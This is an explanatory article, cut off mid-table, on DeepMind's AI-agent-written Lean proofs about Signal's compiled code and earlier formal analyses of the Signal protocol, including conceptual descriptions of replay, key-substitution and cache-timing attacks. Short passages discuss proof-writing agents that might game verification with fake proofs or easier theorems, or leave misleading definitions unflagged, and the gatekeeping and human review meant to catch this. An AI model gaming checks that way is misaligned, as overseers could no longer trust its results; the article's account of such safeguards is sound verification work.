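# Google DeepMind's release of its Signal verification proofs, and how Signal and cryptographers responded

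## How Signal protects messages, and what it means to prove it

On 10 November 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published about 6.5 million lines of mathematical proof about the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. A system of AI agents named AlphaProof Code wrote the proofs, and a computer checked every step. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) call them the first proofs to tie the security guarantees of a widely used cryptographic protocol to an implementation's unmodified code.

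The Signal protocol is the set of rules by which two devices agree on keys and encrypt what they send each other. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Google Messages use it as well as Signal, so billions of people depend on it. libsignal is Signal's open-source library that implements the protocol, mainly in the programming language Rust. The DeepMind proofs concern libsignal and do not automatically extend to other programs that follow the protocol. WhatsApp, for example, runs a modified copy of libsignal, and *From Specs to Apps* (Said and Morio, 2026) reports previously undocumented differences between the two versions.

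### One message from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice writes to Bob for the first time while his phone is off. Their phones need a shared secret, but only Alice's is online, and everything between them passes through a server that neither Alice nor Bob should have to trust. Signal's handshake here is PQXDH (Post-Quantum Extended Diffie-Hellman), which *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) sets out step by step.

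PQXDH combines a Diffie-Hellman exchange with a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side keeps a private key and shares a matching public key. Alice combines her private key with Bob's public key, Bob combines his private key with Alice's public key, and both get the same number. An eavesdropper who sees only the public keys cannot feasibly compute it. Signal does this with elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In a KEM, Alice wraps a fresh random secret using Bob's public key, and only Bob's private key unwraps it. Signal uses ML-KEM (formerly Kyber), which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

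Bob's phone has uploaded a stock of public keys in advance. There is a long-term identity key, a signed prekey that the phone replaces every week or month or so, a supply of one-time prekeys, and a similar set of KEM keys. Alice's phone fetches one bundle, checks Bob's signatures on it and stops if any check fails. It then makes a throwaway key pair, computes up to four Diffie-Hellman values and one KEM secret (SS), and feeds them all into a key derivation function (KDF), which turns them into a single session key:

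SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

DH1 uses Alice's identity key and DH2 uses Bob's, which ties the result to both of them. DH3 and DH4 combine Alice's throwaway key with Bob's signed prekey and one-time prekey, respectively. Alice's phone sends its first encrypted message with the public values Bob's phone needs to repeat the calculation. Both phones then delete the temporary values used in the calculation, and Bob's also deletes the private halves of the one-time keys. Someone who steals every remaining key from Bob's phone a month later still cannot rebuild SK. If the server had run out of one-time prekeys, that protection starts only once Bob's phone has replaced its longer-lived prekeys and deleted the old ones.

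The calculation cannot show that the identity key stored under Bob's name belongs to Bob. Alice and Bob have to check that themselves, for instance by scanning a QR code. In Symbolic Software's (2026) automated analysis, all six security properties tested failed across all three messages in the model when an attacker could replace both identity keys. PQXDH keeps recorded messages secret from a future quantum computer, but its authentication still relies on elliptic curves, so an attacker with such a computer during the handshake could impersonate either side.

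After the handshake, Signal encrypts each message with a new key. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) builds up Signal's scheme for changing the keys, the Triple Ratchet, from simpler parts. In the symmetric ratchet, each phone holds a chain key. For each message, it runs the chain key through a one-way function to get a message key and the next chain key, then deletes the old chain key. The Diffie-Hellman ratchet adds fresh randomness. Every message carries the sender's current public key, and when a phone receives a new one, it makes a new key pair and mixes the new Diffie-Hellman results into the chains. These two ratchets make up the older Double Ratchet.

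In October 2025 Signal announced an addition to its protocol, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet (SPQR), which regularly mixes in new ML-KEM secrets. An ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for an elliptic-curve key. Connell and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* that the phones therefore split the key into pieces and attach one to each message, so a new post-quantum secret arrives only after dozens of messages. The Triple Ratchet derives each message's encryption key from one Double Ratchet key and one SPQR key, so an attacker needs both to read the message.

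Deleting and replacing keys gives Signal two properties. *Forward secrecy* means that keys stolen today do not reveal earlier messages. *Post-compromise security* means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. Suppose an eavesdropper, Mallory, records all the encrypted traffic. At noon she copies every key on Alice's phone, then loses access to the phone.

| Time | What happens | Can Mallory decrypt it? | Why |
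|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00–11:50 | Alice sends A1, Bob answers B1, Alice sends A2 | No | Alice's phone has already deleted these message keys and the chain keys behind them |
| 12:00 | Mallory copies the keys | | |
| 12:10 | Alice sends A3 | Yes | The stolen chain key yields the next message key |
| 12:30 | Bob answers B2, with a new public key | Yes | Mallory combines Bob's new public key with Alice's stolen private key |
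| 12:40 | Alice sends A4 | No | Alice's phone made a new key pair when B2 arrived, and Mallory has neither private key |

The morning's messages show forward secrecy, and A4 shows post-compromise security. Recovery required a reply from Bob. If Alice had sent ten messages after noon before Bob replied, Mallory would have read all ten. Forward secrecy covers only recorded traffic, so if A1 is still in the chat history on Alice's phone, Mallory can read it there. If one of Bob's morning messages was lost in transit, Alice's phone may have kept its key in case the message arrived late, and in that case Mallory now has the key.

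If Mallory keeps the recording until she has a quantum computer, she can read more of the messages sent after noon, because she can undo the Diffie-Hellman step that protected A4. The conversation stays readable until two new ML-KEM secrets have been mixed into the keys, because she may have stolen the private key for the first, which was already in progress.

The table also assumes that Mallory only listens. With the stolen keys, she could place herself between the two phones, substitute her own public keys at every exchange and keep reading messages indefinitely, as Perrin and colleagues acknowledge. Said and Morio point out that two phones can hold several sessions with each other, and that the software that creates and selects sessions can undo the recovery that the ratchet achieves within one of them. A theorem labelled "post-compromise security" may therefore cover a single session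 or a whole conversation, and Signal's design does not provide the stronger conversation-level guarantee.

### Design, source code and machine code

The description so far covers Signal's design, but a phone runs a program that implements it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program has a stated property, with a computer checking the proof. Researchers do this at several levels, and PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* notes that the properties and tools differ between levels. For example, the handshake requires Bob's phone to delete the private half of a one-time prekey after using it, a small step that verification at some levels can miss.

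To verify a protocol's design, researchers write its rules as a mathematical model and prove that no attacker of a given kind can break a property such as forward secrecy. Deleting old keys is one line of the model. If a programmer forgets that step in the app, forward secrecy is lost, even though messages still arrive and decrypt, ordinary tests pass, and the proof about the model remains correct. Programs can depart from their models in many other ways, such as skipping a check or using a different cipher.

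Proofs about source code close part of that gap, though often for more modest properties. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen helped verify both the design and the code of SPQR when Signal built it. The design proofs dealt with security against an attacker. The code proofs showed that the core of the Rust code never panics (halts on an internal error) and meets some correctness goals, but a function can meet its description and still be part of an insecure protocol.

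A compiler translates the source code into the machine instructions that the processor runs, and rearranges it for speed. If the source overwrites a key with zeros and never reads that memory again, an optimising compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary. The key then stays in memory, and a proof about the source code will not reveal this.

DeepMind worked on the compiled instructions, in AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. A proof at this level does not depend on the compiler being correct. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues make this case for low-level verification in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, where they also stress how hard it is to reason about assembly code against a realistic model of the machine. The proof cannot cover anything the model omits. If the model does not include time, for example, the proof cannot rule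 out code that runs slightly longer for some keys than for others and so leaks them to anyone who can time it. Such leaks, called side channels, need separate proofs. Nasrabadi (2025) studied some that arise inside the processor, as part of work on verifying protocols in ARM and RISC-V machine code. A machine-code proof could show that the program overwrites Bob's prekey in memory, but not that the phone's storage chip holds no older copy.

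### Symbolic and computational proofs

Security proofs also differ in how they treat the cryptography. A *symbolic* proof treats cryptographic operations as unbreakable black boxes. An encryption of message *m* under key *k* reveals *m* to anyone who holds *k* and nothing to anyone else. The attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay or recombine messages, but can compute only what the rules allow. Programs such as ProVerif and Tamarin can check every possible attack within those rules. This approach is good at finding logical errors. PQXDH has a known weakness of that type. If Alice's first message used no one-time prekey, an attacker can send it to Bob again and his phone will accept it a second time, unless the later protocol prevents that.

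Real ciphers are not black boxes. In a *computational* proof, keys and messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program with a realistic amount of computing time, free to guess. The theorem puts a ceiling on its chance of success. In simplified form:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ ε(Diffie-Hellman) + ε(signature) + ε(KEM) + ε(cipher)

Each ε is the best chance that a comparable attacker has of breaking that one ingredient. The proof is by contradiction. If an attacker could break the protocol more often than the theorem allows, the same attack could be used to break an ingredient, which the theorem assumes is infeasible. The result therefore depends on its assumptions. Kret and Schmidt report both symbolic and computational proofs for PQXDH. The computational proof assumes that no key is used for both signing and Diffie-Hellman, but Signal's identity keys are used for both, and according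 to the specification, a full proof covering this double use "is still needed". Calling that work "proven secure" would have been fair but would have left out this gap. DeepMind's release also contains both kinds of proof.

### What the computer checks and what people have to check

DeepMind's agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking that every part of the expression, which can be enormous, has the right type. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

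The kernel checks an expression the same way whether a mathematician or an AI agent produced it, and however many failed attempts came first. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text, explains that the proof-writing engine only proposes proofs, and the kernel decides whether to accept them. The 6.5 million lines can therefore count as evidence even though nobody will read them. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small, and *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) points out that several independently written kernels can recheck exported proofs.

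The kernel does not judge whether the statement was worth proving. Here is a complete Lean file about an encryption scheme:

```lean
def encrypt (key msg : Nat) : Nat := msg
def decrypt (key ct : Nat) : Nat := ct

theorem round_trip (key msg : Nat) :
    decrypt key (encrypt key msg) = msg := rfl
```

The theorem states that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original, for every key and every message. It is true, and the kernel accepts the one-word proof. But `encrypt` ignores the key and returns the message unchanged, so anyone on the network can read everything. The *specification*, the formal statement of what is to be proved, required correct decryption but not secrecy. De Moura presents a theorem with a similar gap for the compression library zlib. It states that decompression always recovers the original data, which would also be true of a "compressor" that merely copied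 its input, with a decompressor to match. The zlib program had also passed the library's test suite, which a copying program would presumably have failed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI agents, also recommends combining proofs with tests. A proof covers all inputs but only the stated property, so a test may catch a fault that the specification left out, even though it covers only a few inputs.

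Adding secrecy to the toy specification is hard because it requires defining the attacker, including whether she can alter messages or only read them, and which keys she can steal and when. A theorem that A1 stays secret as long as Mallory never steals a key may be valid, but it doesn't cover forward secrecy.

The specification is part of what verifiers call the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it claims. For a proof about machine code, this includes the model of the processor. If the model misdescribes one instruction, the theorem may not apply to the real processor. The trusted base also includes the cryptographic assumptions and any axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. According to *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, false or contradictory axioms undermine everything built on them, so Lean records which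 ones each proof uses. The axiom behind the placeholder `sorry` can prove any statement and should not be used in a finished proof.

Proofs written by AI raise a further concern, because an agent under pressure to finish might find a trick that only looks like a proof. Lean's manual lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for extra precautions. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The check is still meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct.

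Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean specifications that are easier to review because they follow a published standard almost line by line and engineers can run them against official test values. That works for an algorithm such as ML-KEM, whose standard gives precise steps. Forward secrecy for a messaging app has no official test values, so reviewers have to compare the formal statement with what they think users should be able to rely on. DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and Lean cannot check whether those describe the right thing.

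## Proofs about Signal before November 2026

By the time DeepMind published its proofs, researchers had been analysing Signal formally for almost ten years. They began with the protocol's design and later moved on to source code, but they proved much less about Signal's own code than about its design. One group worked from compiled programs and tried its method on WhatsApp.

### Two analyses in 2017

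Signal's developers wrote the code before the specifications, so early analysts had to work out the protocol from the code. Katriel Cohn-Gordon and colleagues did this mainly with the Java version that Android phones used, then proved by hand that the handshake and the Double Ratchet keep their keys secret.

The usual definitions of secure key exchange did not fit Signal, which changes keys with every message. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues treated a conversation as a tree of stages, each with its own key. For each type of stage, they specified which combinations of stolen keys would let an attacker compute that stage's key. They proved that in all other cases the attacker cannot tell the key from a random one, assuming that the key derivation function behaves like a random function and that computing a Diffie-Hellman secret is hard even for someone who can check guesses. They found no major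 flaws in the design. The proof leaves out the messages themselves, because an attacker could otherwise tell a real key from a random one by trying it on a message.

Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet (2017), in *Automated Verification for Secure Messaging Protocols and their Implementations*, used automated tools instead and tried to keep the proof matched to a running program. They wrote their own variant of the Signal protocol in ProScript, a restricted form of JavaScript, and built a compiler that turns ProScript code into a model for the verifier ProVerif, so they could regenerate the model whenever the code changed. The program became part of Cryptocat, Kobeissi's desktop messenger, which had thousands of users.

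They used ProVerif to show that two messages between Alice and Bob stay confidential and authentic, with forward secrecy and recovery after a theft, even if a corrupt third user is also talking to both of them. The simplest secrecy check took four minutes. Checking the authentication of a single message took more than 29 hours when all three users could start and answer conversations.

They also found two new attacks. In one, an attacker replays a first message that used no one-time prekey. The proposed fix was for each phone to remember the throwaway keys it has already seen from each sender. In the other, an attacker who has stolen the private half of Bob's signed prekey can write to Bob as Alice. This works because only one of the Diffie-Hellman values in the handshake, DH1, depends on Alice's identity key, and the attacker can compute DH1 from the stolen key and Alice's public key.

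The computational proof, which Kobeissi and colleagues produced with the tool CryptoVerif, was more limited. It covered only a single message, and therefore not the ratchet, because the tool could not handle longer exchanges. They also had to rewrite the model by hand, so it was no longer automatically linked to the program. Because no standard assumption covers Signal's use of one key for both signing and Diffie-Hellman, they gave each user a separate key for each, which added 32 bytes.

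*Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages*, a later paper from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, describes a teaching tool that runs this kind of symbolic check on the older handshake and the Double Ratchet in minutes. If Alice and Bob start with each other's real identity keys, five of the six properties hold. The exception is authentication of Alice's first message, which the protocol cannot fully establish until Bob has replied.

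### The PQXDH analysis and Signal's changes

A team from Cryspen, Signal and the French research institute Inria analysed PQXDH within a month of Signal publishing it in 2023. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) reported no serious problem in the design, but found several places where someone could follow the specification and still build something insecure.

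One problem involved the encoding of public keys. If elliptic-curve keys and KEM keys had the same length and nothing marked their type, a malicious server could give Alice's phone one of Bob's correctly signed curve keys in place of his KEM key. Her phone would try to wrap a secret with the curve key, and the attacker could probably guess the result. If the server instead substituted a KEM key for a curve key, three of the four Diffie-Hellman values would become weak. Adding a post-quantum KEM could therefore have made the handshake weaker than X3DH, the older handshake it extends. Signal's app was safe because the two kinds of key differ in length and each starts with a byte that identifies its type.

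A second problem, which the team called a re-encapsulation attack, starts with the theft of one of Bob's private KEM keys:

1. The attacker gets Alice's phone to use the matching public key, and so learns the secret SS that her phone wraps with it.
2. The attacker makes a new ciphertext that unwraps to the same SS under a different KEM key of Bob's, which nobody has stolen.
3. Bob's phone accepts the new ciphertext and computes a session key from a secret that the attacker knows.

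One stolen key would therefore compromise the KEM secrets in later handshakes too, even after Bob's phone had deleted that key. The standard security definition for KEMs does not rule this out. Kyber prevents the attack by mixing the public key into the secret, but the team noted that two other post-quantum designs, HQC and BIKE, do not mix it in directly.

The team also noticed that Bob's phone signed its one-time KEM keys and its longer-lived "last-resort" key in the same format. Alice's phone could not distinguish the two, so it could not determine whether Bob's phone would delete the private half straight away.

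Signal published a second version of the specification in response. It requires that different kinds of key never share an encoding, and asks that clients be able to tell a last-resort key from a one-time key. If the KEM does not already tie its secret to the public key, Alice's phone must include that key in the data it authenticates with her first message. *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2024) supports each change with a proof.

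The team used ProVerif to prove secrecy, authentication and forward secrecy for the revised design, and to list the exact conditions under which an attacker could break these properties. They used CryptoVerif to prove that recorded messages stay secret from an attacker who later gets a quantum computer, as long as nobody could forge Bob's signatures at the time of the handshake. They described this as the first machine-checked post-quantum security proof of a real-world protocol.

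The models covered one message and no reply. The team assumed that nobody steals one-time keys. It did not model the deletion of those keys, so the proofs could not cover replays. An early model also left out a label that Signal feeds into the key derivation function, and ProVerif reported several attacks that the label prevents. Leaving out a different detail could have hidden a real attack.

### SPQR and checks that run during development

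Cryspen worked with Signal from the start of the design of SPQR, the post-quantum ratchet that Signal announced in October 2025. According to Bhargavan, they chose ProVerif because Signal's engineers found its models easy to read and write. Cryspen helped with the first models, and the engineers revised them as the design changed, checking whether each new idea broke a security property.

SPQR also needed an implementation of ML-KEM. Signal used the one in libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library in Rust. Cryspen had proved that this code never panics, computes the right results, and is "secret independent", which means roughly that secret values do not affect which steps it takes or which memory addresses it reads. SPQR sends keys in pieces, so Signal asked for a new interface that carries out the ML-KEM operations in stages. Cryspen wrote it and helped integrate it.

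Secret independence matters in practice. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan recounts that verifying the Rust code led to the discovery of KyberSlash, a timing leak in other implementations of Kyber. Those implementations divided numbers that depended on a secret, and on some processors division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The code still gave correct answers, so testing its output would not have revealed the leak.

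The two teams used a tool called hax to translate SPQR's own Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. They then produced the code proofs described earlier, on panics and some correctness goals. Ruling out panics matters because a malformed message that caused one might crash the app.

The ProVerif models and the F* proofs are both part of Signal's continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when developers change the code. If a change breaks a property that the F* proofs depend on, the checks report an error. The 2017 analyses, by contrast, described the protocol at one point in time and could go out of date with the next version.

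But the F* proofs did not show that the Rust code followed the ProVerif models in every way that matters for security. Bhargavan wrote that verifying the full Signal codebase was "still some distance away".

### CryptoBap and compiled programs

CryptoBap, a research tool from the CISPA research centre in Germany and its collaborators, builds a model of a protocol from the compiled program. Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati introduced it in *CryptoBap* (2023) for ARMv8 and RISC-V machine code. The tool translates the machine code into a simpler language, then runs the program along every path, with symbols in place of actual values, to model what it sends, receives and computes. ProVerif or CryptoVerif can then analyse that model. The largest test cases were TinySSH, a program for secure remote login, and the VPN protocol WireGuard.

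Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2025), in *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations*, extended the tool and applied it to WhatsApp Desktop, whose source code is not public. They extracted models of the Double Ratchet and the session-management code from the program file. They proved forward secrecy but found that post-compromise security failed against an attacker who had cloned the victim's stored state, a weakness other researchers had already found in the Signal app.

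They also found a new side channel. WhatsApp Desktop runs different code when a user first contacts someone than when the two have been in touch before. Another program on the same computer can detect this by filling the processor's instruction cache with its own instructions, waiting while WhatsApp runs, and then timing how long its instructions take to load. Those that WhatsApp's code has pushed out of the cache load more slowly. An attacker could use this to identify the victim's contacts. The researchers told Meta in March 2025, and Meta confirmed the problems.

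WhatsApp was close to the limit of what the method could handle. The protocol verifiers never finished when every memory operation was included, so Nasrabadi and colleagues proved forward secrecy with a simpler extraction that abstracts away the effects of memory. They also treated calls to cryptographic libraries as black boxes. The proof therefore covers a simplified model of selected parts of WhatsApp.

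Chaudhuri and colleagues call their proofs the first to connect protocol security to unmodified code, but CryptoBap had already worked on the unmodified program file of WhatsApp, which is at least as widely used as Signal. DeepMind's claim to be first presumably depends on how much more closely its proofs follow what the code does.

### Signal Shot

In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO began Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal in Lean. Leonardo de Moura is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Rolfe Schmidt, a cryptographer at Signal, had coauthored the PQXDH specification and the 2023 analysis of it. The physicist Max Tegmark presented the project for the Beneficial AI Foundation at a workshop in Paris on 20 April. In *Software Verification in Lean*, Bhargavan (2026) described Signal Shot as a challenge to the community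 to verify both the Signal protocol and the app, and said Cryspen intended to contribute its tools and expertise.

In a talk before the launch, de Moura argued that AI was already good enough at writing proofs and that the remaining obstacle was "platform readiness". A project of Signal's size produces thousands of small statements to prove, and the Lean developers had been building faster tools to handle them. De Moura hoped that Signal Shot would do for software what the Liquid Tensor Experiment had done for mathematics. In that project, volunteers used Lean to check the proof of a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, who had asked for help verifying it.

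Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, set out the stages:

| Stage | Work | Parts of Signal named |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Model the protocols and attackers, and prove security properties | PQXDH, Double Ratchet, SPQR, credentials and others |
| 1B | Translate functions from Rust to Lean and verify them | libsignal's core, protocol and cryptography code; SPQR |
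| 2 | Connect the protocol proofs to the function proofs | |
| 3A | Verify session management | |
| 3B | Verify the protocols in combination | |

Stage 2 is the connection that was missing from the SPQR work. For example, Bob's phone must delete the private half of a one-time prekey after use. A proof about the protocol assumes that this happens, and a proof about the deletion function can show that the function works. A third proof must show that libsignal calls the function at the right moment.

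Stage 3A would deal with the code that creates and selects sessions, where a conversation can lose the recovery the ratchet provides. A reason for stage 3B came from Bhargavan and colleagues, who had warned in 2023 that running PQXDH alongside X3DH could in theory allow attacks that neither protocol allows by itself.

The project launched with 16 named collaborators, including Bhargavan, Cas Cremers from the team that analysed Signal by hand in 2017, and Samuel Schlesinger of Google, who later coauthored the AlphaProof Code paper.

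### From Rust to Lean

To prove anything about Signal's Rust code in Lean, the project first needs a Lean version of the code. It uses Aeneas, a translator by Son Ho of Microsoft, which Microsoft had already used to verify parts of its SymCrypt library. Here is a small Rust function that adds one to a number in memory:

```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u64) {
    *x += 1;
}
```

Aeneas turns it into something like this:

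```lean
def add_one (x : U64) : Result U64 := x + 1#u64
```

The Rust function changes `x` in place. The Lean function takes the old value and returns a new one, which makes it an ordinary mathematical function and much easier to reason about. Aeneas can do this because Rust doesn't let any other part of a program use a value while one part is able to change it. `Result` allows for failure, since adding one to the largest 64-bit number overflows. A theorem about `add_one` would therefore be that if `x` is less than 2⁶⁴ − 1, the function succeeds and returns `x` + 1.

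A proof about the Lean version applies to the app only if both Aeneas and the compiler translated the Rust correctly. DeepMind avoided both assumptions by working on machine code.

Much of the early work was on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic on which Signal's handshake depends. The library calculates with numbers modulo the prime *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and it stores each number *a* in five 64-bit parts:

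*a* = *a*₀ + 2⁵¹*a*₁ + 2¹⁰²*a*₂ + 2¹⁵³*a*₃ + 2²⁰⁴*a*₄

Each part needs only 51 bits, which leaves room to add several numbers before carrying. This is fast, but it makes the code hard to check by eye. When a part grows too large, the program carries the excess into the next part up. It multiplies any excess from the top part by 19 and adds it to the bottom part, because 2²⁵⁵ and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

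Tegmark used a function from this library to show what a specification looks like. The theorem states that, for every possible input, the output equals the input modulo *p*, and that the output and each of its five parts stay below certain bounds. The bounds matter because parts that are too large could overflow in the next multiplication.

The foundation was also verifying curve25519-dalek with Verus, a tool that keeps specifications and proofs next to the Rust code. In the Lean work, people wrote the specifications, coding agents could write the proofs, and Lean checked them. People then reviewed the proofs for readability, speed and ease of maintenance. Ease of maintenance matters for a library that changes often, because someone will have to repair the proofs when the code changes.

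The foundation built a website called VeriLib to track this work. It maps how functions depend on one another and shows which have specifications and proofs. It also lists every axiom and every use of `sorry`, with a reason for each. In April the project was still asking volunteers to supply specifications and proofs for functions in libsignal and SPQR. Some of these functions were basic, such as addition and subtraction in the arithmetic that SPQR uses to split keys into pieces.

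Work on the protocols was also under way. In the Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean*, Braga wrote Lean versions of X3DH and PQXDH based on the 2024 paper. By June it included a proof that Alice and Bob compute the same session key if both generated their keys honestly and the KEM works correctly. Like the toy theorem about decryption in the previous section, this proof doesn't establish secrecy. The foundation's *Security properties* chapter formally defined the security goals, including message secrecy and protection against an attacker who records messages now and decrypts them later. Proving that PQXDH meets those definitions is a separate and much larger job.

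Few public reports describe Signal Shot's progress between June and October 2026. Under its plan, the project would still have had to connect the protocol proofs to the Rust code even after finishing all of stage 1.

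## What DeepMind proved about Signal's compiled code

Signal Shot planned to verify the protocol and the Rust code separately and connect them later. DeepMind's researchers made the connection from the start, linking the protocol to the compiled program instead of the Rust source. The paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues has nine authors, six at Google DeepMind and three at Google, including the cryptographer Jonathan Katz. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that five specialists directed the AI agents and that the work took four weeks.

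### The program

A library does nothing until a program calls its functions, so the researchers needed a complete program to reason about. They used libsignal-cli, a small command-line test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026), it includes libsignal version 0.105.4 and the spqr library, which the team compiled for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler. Antipov puts the verified code at about 560 kilobytes. At four bytes per AArch64 instruction, that is about 140,000 instructions.

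The proofs cover only this compiled file. The libsignal library also contains code that a one-to-one chat does not need, such as the credentials used for groups. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) stresses that the team did not verify the whole library.

Phones do not run libsignal-cli. The Android and iOS apps also contain libsignal, but Signal compiles it separately for each system, and the resulting instructions differ. The researchers expect their results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That is reasonable for the protocol's logic, but anyone who applies the Linux proofs to an iPhone has to trust the compiler again, and removing the need for that trust was part of the purpose of verifying machine code.

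libsignal also changes quickly. Said and Morio, whose paper on Signal and WhatsApp appeared in September 2026, cite version 0.88.1. By November DeepMind was working on 0.105.4. A theorem about one compiled file does not automatically hold for the next one, even if a programmer has changed only a few lines.

### From security goals to accepted proofs

The first of AlphaProof Code's four parts is an agent that writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. The researchers used several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal statements. Antipov names two of them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mistakes at this stage are the most dangerous because Lean cannot catch them. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's announcement that human experts reviewed every specification.

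The second part is a formal semantics of AArch64, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. These two instructions, which are an illustration and not taken from libsignal, erase a 32-byte key:

```
stp xzr, xzr, [x0]
stp xzr, xzr, [x0, #16]
```

The register `xzr` always reads as zero, and `x0` holds the memory address where the key begins. Each instruction stores two eight-byte zeros, the first at that address and the second 16 bytes further on. Let *a* be the address, *M*(*i*) the byte at address *i* before the two instructions run, and *M*′(*i*) the byte there afterwards. A theorem about this code could be:

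*M*′(*i*) = 0 if *a* ≤ *i* < *a* + 32, and *M*′(*i*) = *M*(*i*) otherwise

It holds for every starting state in which the program may write to those 32 bytes. The second half is necessary because code that wiped the phone's entire memory would satisfy the first half.

The proof relies on the semantics for the effect of each `stp`. If the semantics described `stp` as storing more bytes than the real instruction does, Lean could accept a proof that the key is gone while part of it is still in memory. The semantics and the specifications together make up the roughly 26,000 trusted lines.

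Two instructions in sequence are easy to verify, but real code has branches and loops, and a theorem about it has to cover every message of every length, in whatever order the network delivers them. No one can check every possible run individually. For a loop, the usual method is to find a statement that is true before the first pass and that each pass preserves, and to prove both facts. Finding such statements is much of the work in ordinary verification.

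The third part of AlphaProof Code, a team of autonomous agents running on Gemini Carbon, does that work by searching for proofs. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or some 46 lines for each machine instruction and 250 for each trusted line. The short description attached to the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure, "over three million lines". The announcement's text, as Schneier quotes it, has "over six million", which agrees with the paper. The lower number may be left over from an earlier count.

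The fourth part is a gate that accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the specification people approved. An agent therefore cannot get past a hard theorem by proving an easier one with a similar name. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this step gatekeeping, and it serves the same purpose as the comparator tool that Lean's manual recommends for proofs from untrusted sources.

The agents then audited the finished proofs and flagged places that needed human review. DeepMind says these make up one percent of the codebase. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted part. To review them all in the four weeks, five people would each have had to read 650 lines every working day, which is a lot for formal mathematics, though more than five may have taken part.

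The agents chose that one percent themselves. An agent's oversight could not have made a false theorem pass, but it could have left a misleading definition unflagged, such as one that makes "secret" mean less than a reader would assume. Humans reviewed every specification, whether or not the agents had flagged it, and that review is the main protection against misleading definitions.

Google has not disclosed the cost. According to VPNLab.io, the company told *WIRED* that the approach is computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before it can scale to all software. Five people working for four weeks is little human time for a result like this, but without knowing the computing cost, it is impossible to say how much cheaper the method is than employing more experts.

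### The theorems

The paper contains ten theorems, some symbolic and some computational. The computational theorems cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together, so they apply to both the handshake and the messages that follow. The 2017 and 2023 computational proofs with CryptoVerif stopped after one message.

Cryptographers usually define security in a computational theorem as a game between an attacker and a referee. For confidentiality it goes roughly like this:

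1. Mallory controls the network between Alice's program and Bob's. She can delay, drop, alter or invent messages, and she can steal keys at certain times.
2. She chooses two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁. The referee secretly flips a coin *b*, and Alice's program encrypts *m*₀ or *m*₁ accordingly.
3. Mallory carries on for as long as her computing time allows, then guesses *b*.

She can be right half the time by guessing blindly, so her success is measured by how much better she does than that:

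Adv(Mallory) = | Pr[her guess is right] − ½ |

The theorem gives an upper bound on this number. For authenticity, Mallory instead wins if Bob's program accepts as Alice's a message that Alice's program never sent.

Forward secrecy and post-compromise security use the same game but allow different thefts. In the earlier example, Mallory stole Alice's keys at noon. For forward secrecy, the coin decides the content of a message from that morning, such as A1. For post-compromise security, it decides the content of A4, the first message after the conversation recovered. The rules have to forbid some thefts. If Mallory could steal the key to A4 itself, she would win every time, whatever the design.

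The main properties among the ten theorems are these:

| Property | In plain words | Kind of proof | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message confidentiality | Mallory learns nothing about what a message contains except its length | Computational | Classical |
| Message authenticity | Bob's program accepts only messages that Alice's program sent | Computational | Classical |
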